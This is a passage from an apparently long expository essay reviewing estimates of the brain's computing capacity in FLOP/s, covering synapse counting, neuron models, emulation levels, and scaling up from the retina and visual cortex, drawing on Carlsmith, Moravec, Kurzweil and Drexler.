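An average of one impulse a second is already near the limit of what the brain's energy supply can support. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie used the energy needed for each impulse to estimate that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 impulses a second. Even with assumptions that all understate that energy, he got only 0.94. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and an average of 13 would use more than the whole body does. On Lennie's figures, four of the five authors in the table assumed firing rates that would need more energy than the body could supply. Electrode recordings often show higher rates, but they tend to pick out active cells. By one estimate, more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent.

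Many of the experts Carlsmith consulted still work with 1 to 10 impulses a second. He settled on 0.1 to 1, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events a second for 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Ralph Merkle got about 2 × 10¹⁵ by working from the energy that impulses dissipate instead of counting them.

### What one event costs

The simplest estimate is one FLOP per impulse at each synapse. An impulse either arrives or doesn't, so a program only has to add the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, without multiplying anything. Artificial neural networks do multiply, because their units send graded numbers, so they use two FLOPs per connection. But a graded number corresponds to a firing rate, which takes several impulses to convey, so each impulse may still need fewer than two FLOPs. The addition doesn't have to be precise. Estimates of how finely a synapse or a neuron's voltage can vary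 range from a fraction of a bit to about 7 bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough.

At a real synapse, an impulse opens channels in the receiving cell that take time to close, so current keeps flowing for some milliseconds, and its timing can affect when the cell fires. In a 2010 estimate meant as a lower bound, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar counted 40 FLOPs for this response, 1 for applying the weight and 10 for learning, or about 50 per impulse at each synapse. With 2.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 5 impulses a second, that gives 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Two of Carlsmith's experts thought that a model could summarize the time course with little computation or leave it out. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per impulse at each synapse, which covers Sarpeshkar's figure and leaves room for anything else synapses may do.

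All of these figures are based on the assumption that a silent synapse requires no computation. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed time steps, whether or not an impulse has arrived. With one-millisecond steps, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times the number of synaptic events.

Bostrom's estimate falls between the two methods. In a note to the paper, he equates 100 impulses a second with a time resolution of 10 milliseconds. That figure is far too high for a firing rate but rather low for an updating rate. Bostrom concedes that neurons' timing may call for steps of 1 millisecond, which would multiply the total by ten, but he leaves the total unchanged because the other inputs seemed too high.

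### The decision to fire

A model of a neuron also has to compute whether its inputs make it fire. This may require roughly as many voltage checks as there are impulses arriving at the neuron's synapses. Each neuron has thousands of synapses, but at real firing rates each synapse receives an impulse only once every 1 to 10 seconds, while the model may have to check the neuron's voltage a thousand times a second.

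The amount of computation each check requires depends on the model. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, based on experiments on the squid giant axon, tracks the separate currents that produce an impulse and takes about 120 FLOPs for each tenth of a millisecond. Eugene Izhikevich's simpler model has two equations and takes 13 FLOPs per millisecond, about a hundredth as much. Izhikevich argues that it can produce the same range of firing patterns. Neither model includes dendrites in its basic form.

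Inputs that arrive close together on a dendritic branch can strengthen or weaken each other, and branches can fire impulses of their own. In one set of recordings from living animals, there were 5 to 10 times as many impulses in the dendrites as in the cell body.

Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested why computation in dendritic branches might add little to the total. If a model neuron adds up 1,000 inputs at 1 FLOP each and then applies a threshold or similar operation for 10 FLOPs, it uses 1,010 FLOPs. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and apply their own threshold before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120. A dendritic tree cannot have more branches than inputs, so with the same FLOPs per operation the total can grow at most about elevenfold.

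The argument works for a program that processes every input at every step, but it is much weaker for one that processes inputs only when impulses arrive. A neuron with 1,000 inputs, each active once a second, receives an average of one impulse per millisecond, which requires 1 FLOP to process. If the neuron also had a hundred branches that each applied a 10-FLOP threshold every millisecond, those would require 1,000 FLOPs per millisecond.

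The best-known evidence that simulating a neuron takes a lot of computation comes from a study that David Beniaguev and colleagues posted in 2019 and published in 2021. They tested how large an artificial network must be to imitate a single neuron. The neuron was a detailed computer model of a large cell from the fifth layer of the cortex. They fed it random patterns of synaptic input and trained networks to predict its voltage and impulses millisecond by millisecond.

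In the 2020 version, a network with 7 layers of 128 channels succeeded, accounting for 94.6 percent of the variation in voltage. Given one moment when the cell fired and one when it didn't, it would identify which contained the impulse 99 percent of the time. The researchers then removed the current through NMDA receptors, whose channels respond to voltage as well as to the chemical signal. Without that current, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough, so most of the difficulty came from those receptors.

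Carlsmith calculated how much computation the larger network would need. The first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps in 128 channels, which takes 5.7 million multiplications, each followed by an addition. The other six layers take another 3.4 million of these multiply-add pairs. Rounding the total up to 10 million pairs per millisecond, at two FLOPs per pair, gives 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. A V100 graphics chip could run about 5,000 such neurons.

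| Model of one neuron | FLOPs per step | Step | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit | 1 | 10 ms | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 ms | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10¹⁷ |
| Beniaguev and colleagues' network | 2 × 10⁷ | 1 ms | 2 × 10²¹ |

The last row shows that a network of this size is enough to imitate the model cell, and Beniaguev and colleagues expect that a smaller one could be found. Other studies got good results from much simpler models. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues explained 94 percent of the variation in a detailed model neuron's responses with a two-layer network, and 82 percent with one layer. In 2018 Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues used input patterns like those in a living brain and predicted a model cell's voltage with more than 90 percent accuracy by adding up the inputs and applying a single nonlinear step. The cells and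 measures differ, so these percentages are not directly comparable with Beniaguev's. They suggest that a simple model captures most of what dendrites do and that most of the computation goes into reproducing the rest, though nobody knows whether the brain uses it.

A network that predicts a neuron's behavior also need not be equivalent to the neuron. Predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but that doesn't mean a hurricane can do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing equivalence directly by teaching a living neuron a task that their network could learn, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Success would be powerful evidence for the high figure. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he was very skeptical a single neuron could learn such a task.

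### Learning and chemical signals

A machine that can do whatever a person can do must also be able to learn. In the oldest family of theories, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, a synapse changes strength according to the activity on both sides of it. Each update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. Models that give each synapse several interacting variables, so that new memories don't overwrite old ones, may multiply the computation by 2 to 30.

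Some of the changes involved in learning are too rare to add much to the estimate. In the cortex of adult mice, only 3 to 5 percent of spines disappear over two weeks, and a similar share form. However, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may also adjust its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses. Carlsmith considers learning one of the largest uncertainties in the calculation. His best guess is that the 1 to 100 FLOPs per event he allows for transmission also covers learning.

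Chemical signals outside the synapse clearly affect behavior, but most are slow and reach many cells at once. A nerve ending may need about 400 impulses to release one packet of neuropeptides, signaling molecules that drift through the tissue. A program could compute such a signal once and apply it to a whole group of neurons. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, so including them would only double the total even if each glial cell required as much computation as a neuron. By one estimate, a non-neuronal cell uses about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron.

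Direct electrical connections between neurons are harder to dismiss because they pass current continuously, so a model may have to update them every millisecond. They would then add little to the computation needed only if they were at least a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses. Carlsmith adds nothing to his estimate for any of these mechanisms, mainly because most computational neuroscientists treat them as secondary. He admits that this view may reflect old assumptions and the limits of instruments.

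### Reasons to expect a smaller number

Counting every synapse may include more detail than necessary. In some recordings, the activity of several thousand neighboring neurons varied in only about ten independent ways. If those ten variables are all that matters, a machine could track them and ignore the individual cells. Bostrom similarly said that the true requirement could not be much above 10¹⁷ but might be far below it. He thought that a program might replace groups of 1,000 neurons with something that needs much less computation, which would bring the total down to about 10¹⁴, the figure that Hans Moravec had reached from the retina. But he cautioned that unless engineers can work out what such groups do without first building a whole brain, they will find the shortcut only after they have built a machine that matches people.

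Applying the counting method to a chip shows how large the error could be. A V100 has 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles a second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might count one FLOP per transistor per cycle and get 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, 200,000 times what the chip delivers. Similarly, when programmers simulated the 6502 microprocessor transistor by transistor, the simulation ran at a thousandth of the original chip's speed, on a computer with a clock a thousand times as fast. The method can also give too low an estimate if the chosen level of detail leaves out something essential.

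Some direct evidence suggests that exact settings don't always matter. In crabs and lobsters, a circuit of about 30 neurons produces steady rhythms that drive the stomach muscles. Astrid Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit, varying synapse strengths and cell properties, and found that very different settings could produce nearly the same rhythm. Eve Marder, who has studied the circuit for decades, cautions that the real one also moves smoothly between modes, which most models can't do.

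The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, holds about 80 percent of the brain's neurons. A few people born without one reportedly have only mild mental impairments, so an estimate might leave it out. Doing so would probably reduce the count of synaptic events by much less than 80 percent, because the cerebellum's most numerous cells have few synapses each. However, tasks that need fine control of movement, such as calligraphy, may depend on it.

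### From 10¹³ to 10¹⁷

Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s comes from multiplying 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events a second by 1 to 100 FLOPs per event. The bottom of the range combines the lowest estimates of synapse count, firing rate and FLOPs per event, and the top combines the highest.

The estimates for the decision to fire and the computation needed for learning both fall in about the same range, but this is not independent confirmation. Carlsmith says he started from one FLOP per event and noticed that allowing up to 100 would cover most of the other models he thought plausible. He calls his choice of low and high values unprincipled. He also rounds freely, since adding the three top values would give 3 × 10¹⁷.

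Carlsmith also draws on other methods when he judges that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is below 10 percent. Scaling up Beniaguev's network gives 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, so he thinks there is less than a 10 percent chance that a machine needs that much computing. These probabilities are his personal degrees of belief. He is a philosopher by training and consulted more than 30 experts, but he warns that the way he found them may have favored people who expect low requirements.

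Later authors have used numbers from this range as units. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, for example, counts 10¹⁶ FLOP/s as one brain. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough, and with that as the unit, the same computer would count as ten times as many brains.

### Who has to prove what

Experts disagree about these numbers partly because they place the burden of proof differently. Some start from simple models that have had some success and want evidence that more detail is needed. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador believes that something like an integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, captures what a neuron contributes. Others start from the full biophysics and want evidence before they leave anything out. Stephen Larson, who works on a simulation of the worm *C. elegans*, told Carlsmith that although nobody knows how much simplification is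 possible, people should focus on the most conservative estimates of computing needs. Erik De Schutter, who builds detailed models of neurons, argues that evolution works by adding complexity.

Those who favor simple models of neurons can point to artificial neural networks, whose units do little more than add their inputs and apply a threshold. Engineers can also swap one kind of threshold for another without much effect, so the exact rule for when a neuron fires may not matter much either. The success of simple models in neuroscience is weaker evidence, because researchers have had most success near the senses and muscles, where they know what a circuit is for. The circuits they haven't explained may be the ones that simple models can't capture.

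Supporters of detailed models can cite *C. elegans*, a worm with only 302 neurons. When Larson spoke to Carlsmith, no model captured even half of its behavior. But computing power does not seem to be what limits these models, and not understanding a system is poor evidence that it computes a great deal. Eric Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a very modest microprocessor, in which they could observe and alter anything. They found interesting patterns but no useful account of how the chip processes information.

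Carlsmith separates doing neuroscience from making estimates based on its results. A researcher may need to study every detail to learn which ones can be left out. Someone who needs an estimate now should ask what is most likely, and a huge requirement is not the best guess just because it cannot be ruled out. This is a fair reply to those who treat the worst case as the default, but it does not establish that the simplest model is correct. Carlsmith's range spans a factor of 10,000 even though it is mostly based on fairly simple models.

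### Emulation at increasing levels of detail

Emulating a brain means reproducing the internal causes of its behavior, so the modeler can leave out less. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimated the computation required at successive levels of detail.

| What the emulation tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Whole populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual neurons that fire impulses | 10¹⁸ |
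| Electrical behavior within each cell | 10²² |
| Concentrations of chemicals in each cell | 10²⁵ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ |

The computing requirement rises because a finer model has more quantities to update, usually more often. The second row looks too low by the roadmap's own method. Carlsmith notes that the estimate assumes 10¹⁵ parts, 10 FLOPs for each part per step and 1,000 steps a second, which gives 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Estimates for the finest levels are rougher still. The neuroscientist Henry Markram put a real-time molecular simulation of the brain at 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s, more than a trillion times less than the figure in the last row.

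The roadmap grew out of a 2007 workshop. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a summary of published estimates by the research group AI Impacts, reports that the participants considered the levels of detail requiring 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s most plausible. All three figures are above the top of Carlsmith's range, partly because Carlsmith considers only what a machine would need to perform the same tasks as a brain, rather than emulate one. People who attend a workshop on brain emulation may also be unusually inclined to think that detail matters.

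Zanichelli and colleagues quote the roadmap's range as 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, apparently leaving out the level of single molecules, with storage needs between 5 × 10¹⁵ and about 10²⁸ bits. They consider the requirements "radically uncertain" because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs, so they worked out two examples. The simpler one uses integrate-and-fire neurons. The other divides each neuron into five compartments, each with Hodgkin–Huxley equations, and gives it synapses whose strength varies with recent use. Neither emulation includes lasting changes in synapses, so neither could form new memories.

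On these assumptions, a fruit fly's brain fits on a single modern graphics chip. A mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One recent chip can calculate that fast, but it holds at most 288 gigabytes, so the memory alone would take four to seven chips. For a human brain, Zanichelli and colleagues expect the more complex version to need a cluster comparable to the largest that companies have built to train AI.

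The shortage of memory is the opposite of what Bostrom expected in the 1990s. He observed that computers had always had about one byte of memory for every operation per second, and concluded that speed would be the bottleneck in simulating a brain. Speed has since grown faster than memory. Japan's Earth Simulator had 10 terabytes of memory in 2004 and ran at 41 trillion FLOP/s, or about 4 FLOP/s per byte. The American supercomputer El Capitan has 540 times the memory and more than 42,000 times the speed, or 320 FLOP/s per byte. Connections between chips have improved more slowly than either memory or processors, so a simulation spread over thousands of chips can spend much of its time waiting for data.

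Event-driven simulators can reduce computation by updating a synapse only when an impulse reaches it. Zanichelli and colleagues instead update every part of their models every tenth of a millisecond, which for a human brain means 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ synapse updates a second. They estimate that the event-driven method would reduce the total computation by several orders of magnitude. The method suits specialized chips such as those in Intel's Hala Point, a 2024 machine with 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. It is less suitable for Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, whose state changes continuously, and it saves less computation when many neurons fire at once.

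Researchers have already run models about the size of a human brain, including one that Lu and colleagues ran on 14,000 graphics chips in 2024. Zanichelli and colleagues count such models as feasibility tests because they use simplified neurons and show only that computers can handle that many parts. The models cannot reproduce a particular person's brain because nobody has the wiring diagram. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to see synapses is about one cubic millimeter. It contains roughly 16,000 identified cells, and people have fully checked the reconstructions of only 104 neurons.

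## Scaling up from the retina and other functions

A counting estimate has to put a price on each synaptic event without knowing what the event accomplishes. A scaling-up estimate avoids this by starting from a job that a program already does. The author picks a piece of the nervous system, finds a program that does the same work, measures the computing it uses, and multiplies:

computing for the whole brain = cost of the program × (size of the brain ÷ size of the piece).

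If a program needs 10⁹ operations a second to do the work of a ten-thousandth of the brain, scaling up gives 10¹³ for the whole brain. This method does not use synapse counts or firing rates, but it assumes that the program does everything that part of the brain does, that the rest of the brain computes about as intensively, and that the author has chosen the right measure of size.

### Moravec's retina

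The best-known estimate of this kind, from *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (Moravec, 1998), starts from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec chose the retina because neuroscientists understood it unusually well and robot vision programs did similar work.

A human retina has about 100 million neurons, and its output leaves through the million fibers of the optic nerve. Each fiber carries signals about one patch of the image, showing where the light differs between neighboring points (an edge) or between one moment and the next (motion). Moravec counted this as a million detections per image and ten images a second. Robot vision programs took about 100 instructions to make one such detection, so matching the retina takes

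10⁶ detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain's volume is 1,500 cubic centimeters, which Moravec put at 100,000 times the retina's. That gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS, the figure behind his forecast of when cheap computers would match the brain.

The program uses 10 instructions a second for each of the retina's neurons, while the final figure allows 1,000 for each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons. Scaling by volume therefore allots the average brain neuron 100 times as much computation as a retinal one. Even so, Moravec thought 1,000 instructions a second was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in that second. His figure relies on efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, a shortcut Bostrom also considered.

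In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he first counted switching operations, in the early 1970s, and got about 10¹² a second. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he used the retina instead. He estimated 10⁹ operations a second for the retina, the same as in 1998, but only 10¹³ for the brain, a tenth of his 1998 figure. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the multiplier used to scale up from the retina to the brain. He says that he scaled by neuron count in 1988 and later changed to volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones.

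His recollection doesn't quite fit the numbers, since 10¹¹ neurons divided by 10⁸ is 1,000, and the 1988 result requires a multiplier of 10,000. The larger multiplier is midway, on a logarithmic scale, between the ratio of neurons and the ratio of volumes. It looks like a compromise between the two, because the 1988 book already argued that retinal neurons are smaller and more tightly packed than average.

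Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, checked the result against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Ordinary chess programs used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's speed was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, and concluded that the close match supported his figure. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If a brain could perform 10¹⁶ instructions per second, the same match would imply an efficiency of about one in 3,000, which is hardly less believable because chess played no part in human evolution.

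### Does the program do the retina's job?

Carlsmith lists several functions of the retina besides detecting edges and motion. It can anticipate a moving object's position, which makes up for the delay in its light receptors. After a regular series of flashes, it can signal that an expected flash is missing. It also adjusts its sensitivity as the light level changes by a factor of about a billion over a day. Moravec's assumption of ten images a second is also on the low side. He acknowledged in 1988 that people can see flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second, and using that rate would multiply his result by five.

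No artificial retina yet works as well as a real one. Markus Meister told Carlsmith that the obstacle is connecting a device to the right fibers of the optic nerve, so we can infer little from this about how much computing the retina's work requires.

More recent attempts to model the retina have led to much higher estimates of the computation required. Rahul Sarpeshkar assumed one multiplication per synapse, 12 times a second, and got at least 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Others have trained neural networks to predict when individual ganglion cells, whose fibers form the optic nerve, will fire in response to natural scenes. In 2017 Eleanor Batty and colleagues captured about 80 percent of the explainable variation in the firing of primate cells. Carlsmith calculates that their network performs about 10⁵ FLOPs for every 0.83 milliseconds, or 10⁸ FLOP/s. If each of the million ganglion cells needs its own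 network, modeling the whole retina takes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

In 2019 Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer network to predict the responses of salamander retinal cells. The network uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict one cell's responses, but most of that computation is in early layers that many cells can share. If ten cells, a typical number for an experiment, share those layers, the network needs 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per cell. If 2,500 cells share them, one for each point of the small images the network takes in, it needs about 10⁷ per cell. Carlsmith used the lower figure, which gives 10¹³ FLOP/s for a human retina. The ten-cell figure would have given 2 × 10¹⁵, and he says he has no clear basis for choosing the number of cells.

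The lower of the two network estimates Carlsmith adopted is 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Some of the gap arises because predicting a cell's impulses is a harder task than finding edges. The networks may also be wasteful, since nobody has shown that predicting retinal cells' impulses requires networks as large as the ones researchers built. Carlsmith points to EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network that takes in 60 times as many values per picture as the salamander network. It can name the main object in ten pictures a second with half the computing, and it presumably has to find edges along the way.

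The networks are also incomplete. They have been given only small black-and-white images from a narrow range of scenes, and they don't adapt to changing light. A full replica could require more computation. Carlsmith treats the networks as weak evidence that the brain requires more than his counting-based estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

### Choosing the multiplier

The table applies Carlsmith's brain-to-retina ratios to three estimates of the retina's computation. Moravec's estimate is in instructions per second, and the other two are in FLOP/s.

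| Measure of size | Brain ÷ retina | Moravec, 10⁹ | Salamander network, 10¹³ | Primate network, 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |

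Changing the multiplier can change the estimate by a factor of 1,000, and changing the program can change it by a factor of 100,000. Together, these changes produce estimates ranging from 10¹² to 10²⁰.

The wide range for volume comes from disagreement about the size of the retina. Moravec described it as less than a centimeter square and half a millimeter thick, or at most 0.05 cubic centimeters, which makes the brain at least 30,000 times larger. Sarpeshkar's area of 25 square centimeters and thickness of 0.16 millimeters give 0.4 cubic centimeters and a ratio below 4,000. Neither area fits a human eye, which is about 2.4 centimeters across and has a total surface of about 18 square centimeters. The retina lines roughly two-thirds of that surface, or 12 square centimeters. At Sarpeshkar's thickness, this makes the brain about 8,000 times as large as the retina. With that ratio, Moravec's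 method would give 8 × 10¹² instructions per second, less than a tenth of his published estimate.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg argued for scaling by neuron count instead of volume, because retinal and brain tissue differ too much for their volumes to be comparable. He estimated that the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and wrote that Moravec's figure might therefore be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But Sandberg's multiplier is smaller than Moravec's, so it implies that the figure was 10 to 100 times too large.

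Moravec replied that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice as large, using the same energy and materials. He therefore expected evolution to maximize computing per unit of volume, not per neuron. This is a reasonable argument against scaling by neuron count, but it supports scaling by energy use at least as much as by volume. The energy ratio of about 4,000 gives a result much nearer his 1988 figure than his 1998 one.

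### Is the retina typical?

All of these multipliers depend on the assumption that the retina is representative of the brain. In his 2000 essay *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec says that most of the brain remains mysterious but that all its neurons seem to work about as hard as those in the visual system.

In 1998, Sandberg questioned scaling up from the retina to the whole brain. The retina is highly optimized and repetitive, and it has to be flat, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute much more. He instead counted signals between columns of cortical cells and got 10¹⁶ a second, 100 times Moravec's figure. Moravec agreed that the retina is not typical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing program to compare it with. But he rejected counting signals, because "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it."

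He also recognized that his estimate could be too high or too low. Vision is so important, and the retina has to be so thin, that evolution may have packed more computing into it than into average brain tissue, which would make the estimate too high. But evolution may also have found better designs for the rest of the brain, which doesn't need to be transparent, and that would make the estimate too low.

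Carlsmith adds that the retina probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain, has fewer connections per cell and sends fewer signals back to earlier stages. The difference in learning seems most important to him. Several retina specialists were still fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina, and Meister did not see it as especially simple compared with other circuits.

### Kurzweil's two checks

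In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil set Moravec's figure beside two others. The engineer Lloyd Watts had built a working model of parts of the human auditory system, and estimated that locating sounds as well as people do would take 10¹¹ calculations a second. Kurzweil attributed the job to 0.1 percent of the brain:

10¹¹ ÷ 0.001 = 10¹⁴ calculations per second.

The second figure came from a University of Texas simulation of a piece of the cerebellum with 10⁴ neurons. The simulation took 10⁸ calculations per second, or 10⁴ per neuron, which scales up to 10¹⁵ per second for 10¹¹ neurons. Kurzweil thought the similarity of these results supported that general range, and he adopted 10¹⁶ to be cautious.

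The agreement is weaker than it looks. The sound-processing estimate depends on the 0.1 percent share, and a share of 0.01 percent would have given 10¹⁵. The cerebellum is an odd sample to scale by neuron count because its neurons are so small. It has about 69 billion of them, so at 10⁴ calculations per second each, it would need about 7 × 10¹⁴ per second. But the cerebellum is only a tenth of the brain's mass, and scaling by mass gives 7 × 10¹⁵, seven times Kurzweil's result. The cerebellum estimate also has much in common with a counting estimate, because it is based on the computation needed to simulate each neuron.

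### Estimates from the visual cortex

Some evidence supports comparing image-recognition networks with the visual cortex, which does more than the retina. Units in the early layers of these networks respond to edges at particular angles, as do cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues used a network trained to recognize objects to predict the firing of cells in a late visual area of monkeys, and accounted for about half of the explainable variation.

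Carlsmith begins with EfficientNet-B2, which uses about 10⁹ FLOPs per picture. When allowed five guesses from 1,000 labels, it includes the right one about 95 percent of the time, roughly as often as a person. People can recognize about ten pictures a second, so the network would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match that rate. The visual cortex has perhaps 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons. If the network did everything the visual cortex does, matching the whole brain would take only 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s.

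An image-recognition network does much less than the visual cortex, which also supports seeing depth, following movement and guiding action. In mice, running and other movements change the activity of the same V1 cells that respond to pictures. In one set of recordings from monkeys, the picture explained more than 15 percent of the variation in firing for only about half of the V1 cells. Networks also fall short at recognition itself. The accuracy of several networks fell by 40 to 45 percentage points on photographs of everyday objects seen from unusual angles and in unusual places.

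Carlsmith therefore introduces two numbers, which he describes as very made-up. One is the share of the visual cortex's capacity used to recognize pictures, and the other is how much more computing a network would need to do this fully as well as people.

| | Share of visual cortex | Share of brain | Extra computing | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
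| Middle | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 0.3% | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

In the middle row, for example, 10¹⁰ FLOP/s times 100 is 10¹², and dividing by 0.0001 to 0.001 gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶. The choice of task matters as much as either guess. EfficientDet-D7, which also marks where each object is, uses 3 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per picture, 300 times as many as EfficientNet-B2.

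Carlsmith suspects that the share may have no true value. He compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces. A wheelbarrow doesn't do a measurable part of what legs do, so even "at least a millionth" may not be a safe answer. He still finds weak evidence that 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is not far too small. For the result to be well above that, the network would have to account for only about a thousandth of the computing needed to do the work of 1 percent of V1, which seems low.

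### Drexler's comparison

The engineer Eric Drexler applied the same reasoning to several tasks in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. For each task, he estimated what fraction of a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would match a person's pace and what fraction of the brain does the equivalent work. Dividing the second fraction by the first gives the machine's capacity as a multiple of the brain's.

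Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition network from 2015, needs about 10⁹ FLOP/s to transcribe one person talking, a millionth of the capacity of the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s machine that Drexler compared with the brain. He assumed that the equivalent work takes more than a thousandth of the brain's capacity, which implies that the brain's capacity is less than 10¹² FLOP/s and the machine's is more than 1,000 times the brain's. Google's translation network needed 10¹¹ FLOP/s to translate a sentence per second. Drexler assumed that the equivalent work takes 1 percent of the brain's capacity, which implies a total of 10¹³ FLOP/s. Allowing for the uncertainty, he concluded that the machine's capacity is about ten times the brain's or more. AI Impacts quotes his summary that machines of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s "exceed the basic functional capacity of the human brain."

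The conclusion can hold even if his guesses are far off. For a brain to need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the work equivalent to Deep Speech 2's would have to take only a millionth of the brain, or about 86,000 neurons. For translation, the share would have to be a ten-thousandth instead of a hundredth. The translation error is easier to imagine, because a person who translates a sentence usually understands it and could answer questions about it, and much of that understanding may draw on parts of the brain whose work the network didn't do.

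Drexler could compare only tasks that machines already did well in 2019, and these may have been the ones that need the least computing. If reasoning or planning needs more computing for each unit of brain, an average over speech, translation and pictures would underestimate the brain's capacity, and better guesses would not correct this. Drexler argued that computers will already have far more capacity than a brain by the time software with broad abilities exists. He did not claim that the hardware was enough to produce human abilities.

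### What better programs do to the estimates

A scaling-up estimate falls when someone finds a more efficient program for the same task. In 2019, EfficientNet-B2 roughly matched the accuracy of ResNet-152, from 2015, with a tenth of the computing. With the same assumptions about the brain, starting from the older network gives an estimate ten times as high. EfficientDet-D7 likewise beat the previous best object detector with a thirteenth of the computing. A speech recognizer that did Deep Speech 2's job ten times as efficiently would lower Drexler's ceiling from 10¹² to 10¹¹ FLOP/s. Skipping unnecessary work may save more. The chip company Cerebras says that 50 to 98 percent of multiplications in neural networks are unnecessary, and avoiding them all would cut the computing by a factor of 2 to 50.

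These reductions improve an estimate of how much computing is enough, but they add no evidence about how much work the brain does. They also lower the total only if the program still covers the same share of the brain's work, and newer programs often do more. BiT-L, an image network from 2020, performs better on unfamiliar photographs than EfficientNet-B2 but takes about 100 times as much computing. The estimate stays the same if BiT-L does the work of 100 times as much brain, but rises fiftyfold if it does the work of only twice as much. Carlsmith's wheelbarrow problem makes it hard to say which is closer to the truth.

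## Setting limits from energy and communication

Counting synaptic events and scaling up from the retina both require a judgment about what neurons compute. Two other methods let researchers postpone that judgment. One starts from the brain's power supply, because physical operations require energy, and the other from how fast the brain moves signals among its parts. Researchers know both quantities fairly well, but they need a further assumption to convert either into FLOP/s.

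### The least energy an erased bit can cost

Some physical limits on computing are too high to be useful. Carlsmith cites a calculation by Seth Lloyd that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, with a memory that would look like a thermonuclear explosion. A more useful limit comes from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase information. The physicist Rolf Landauer (not the Landauer who tested people's memory) published it in 1961.

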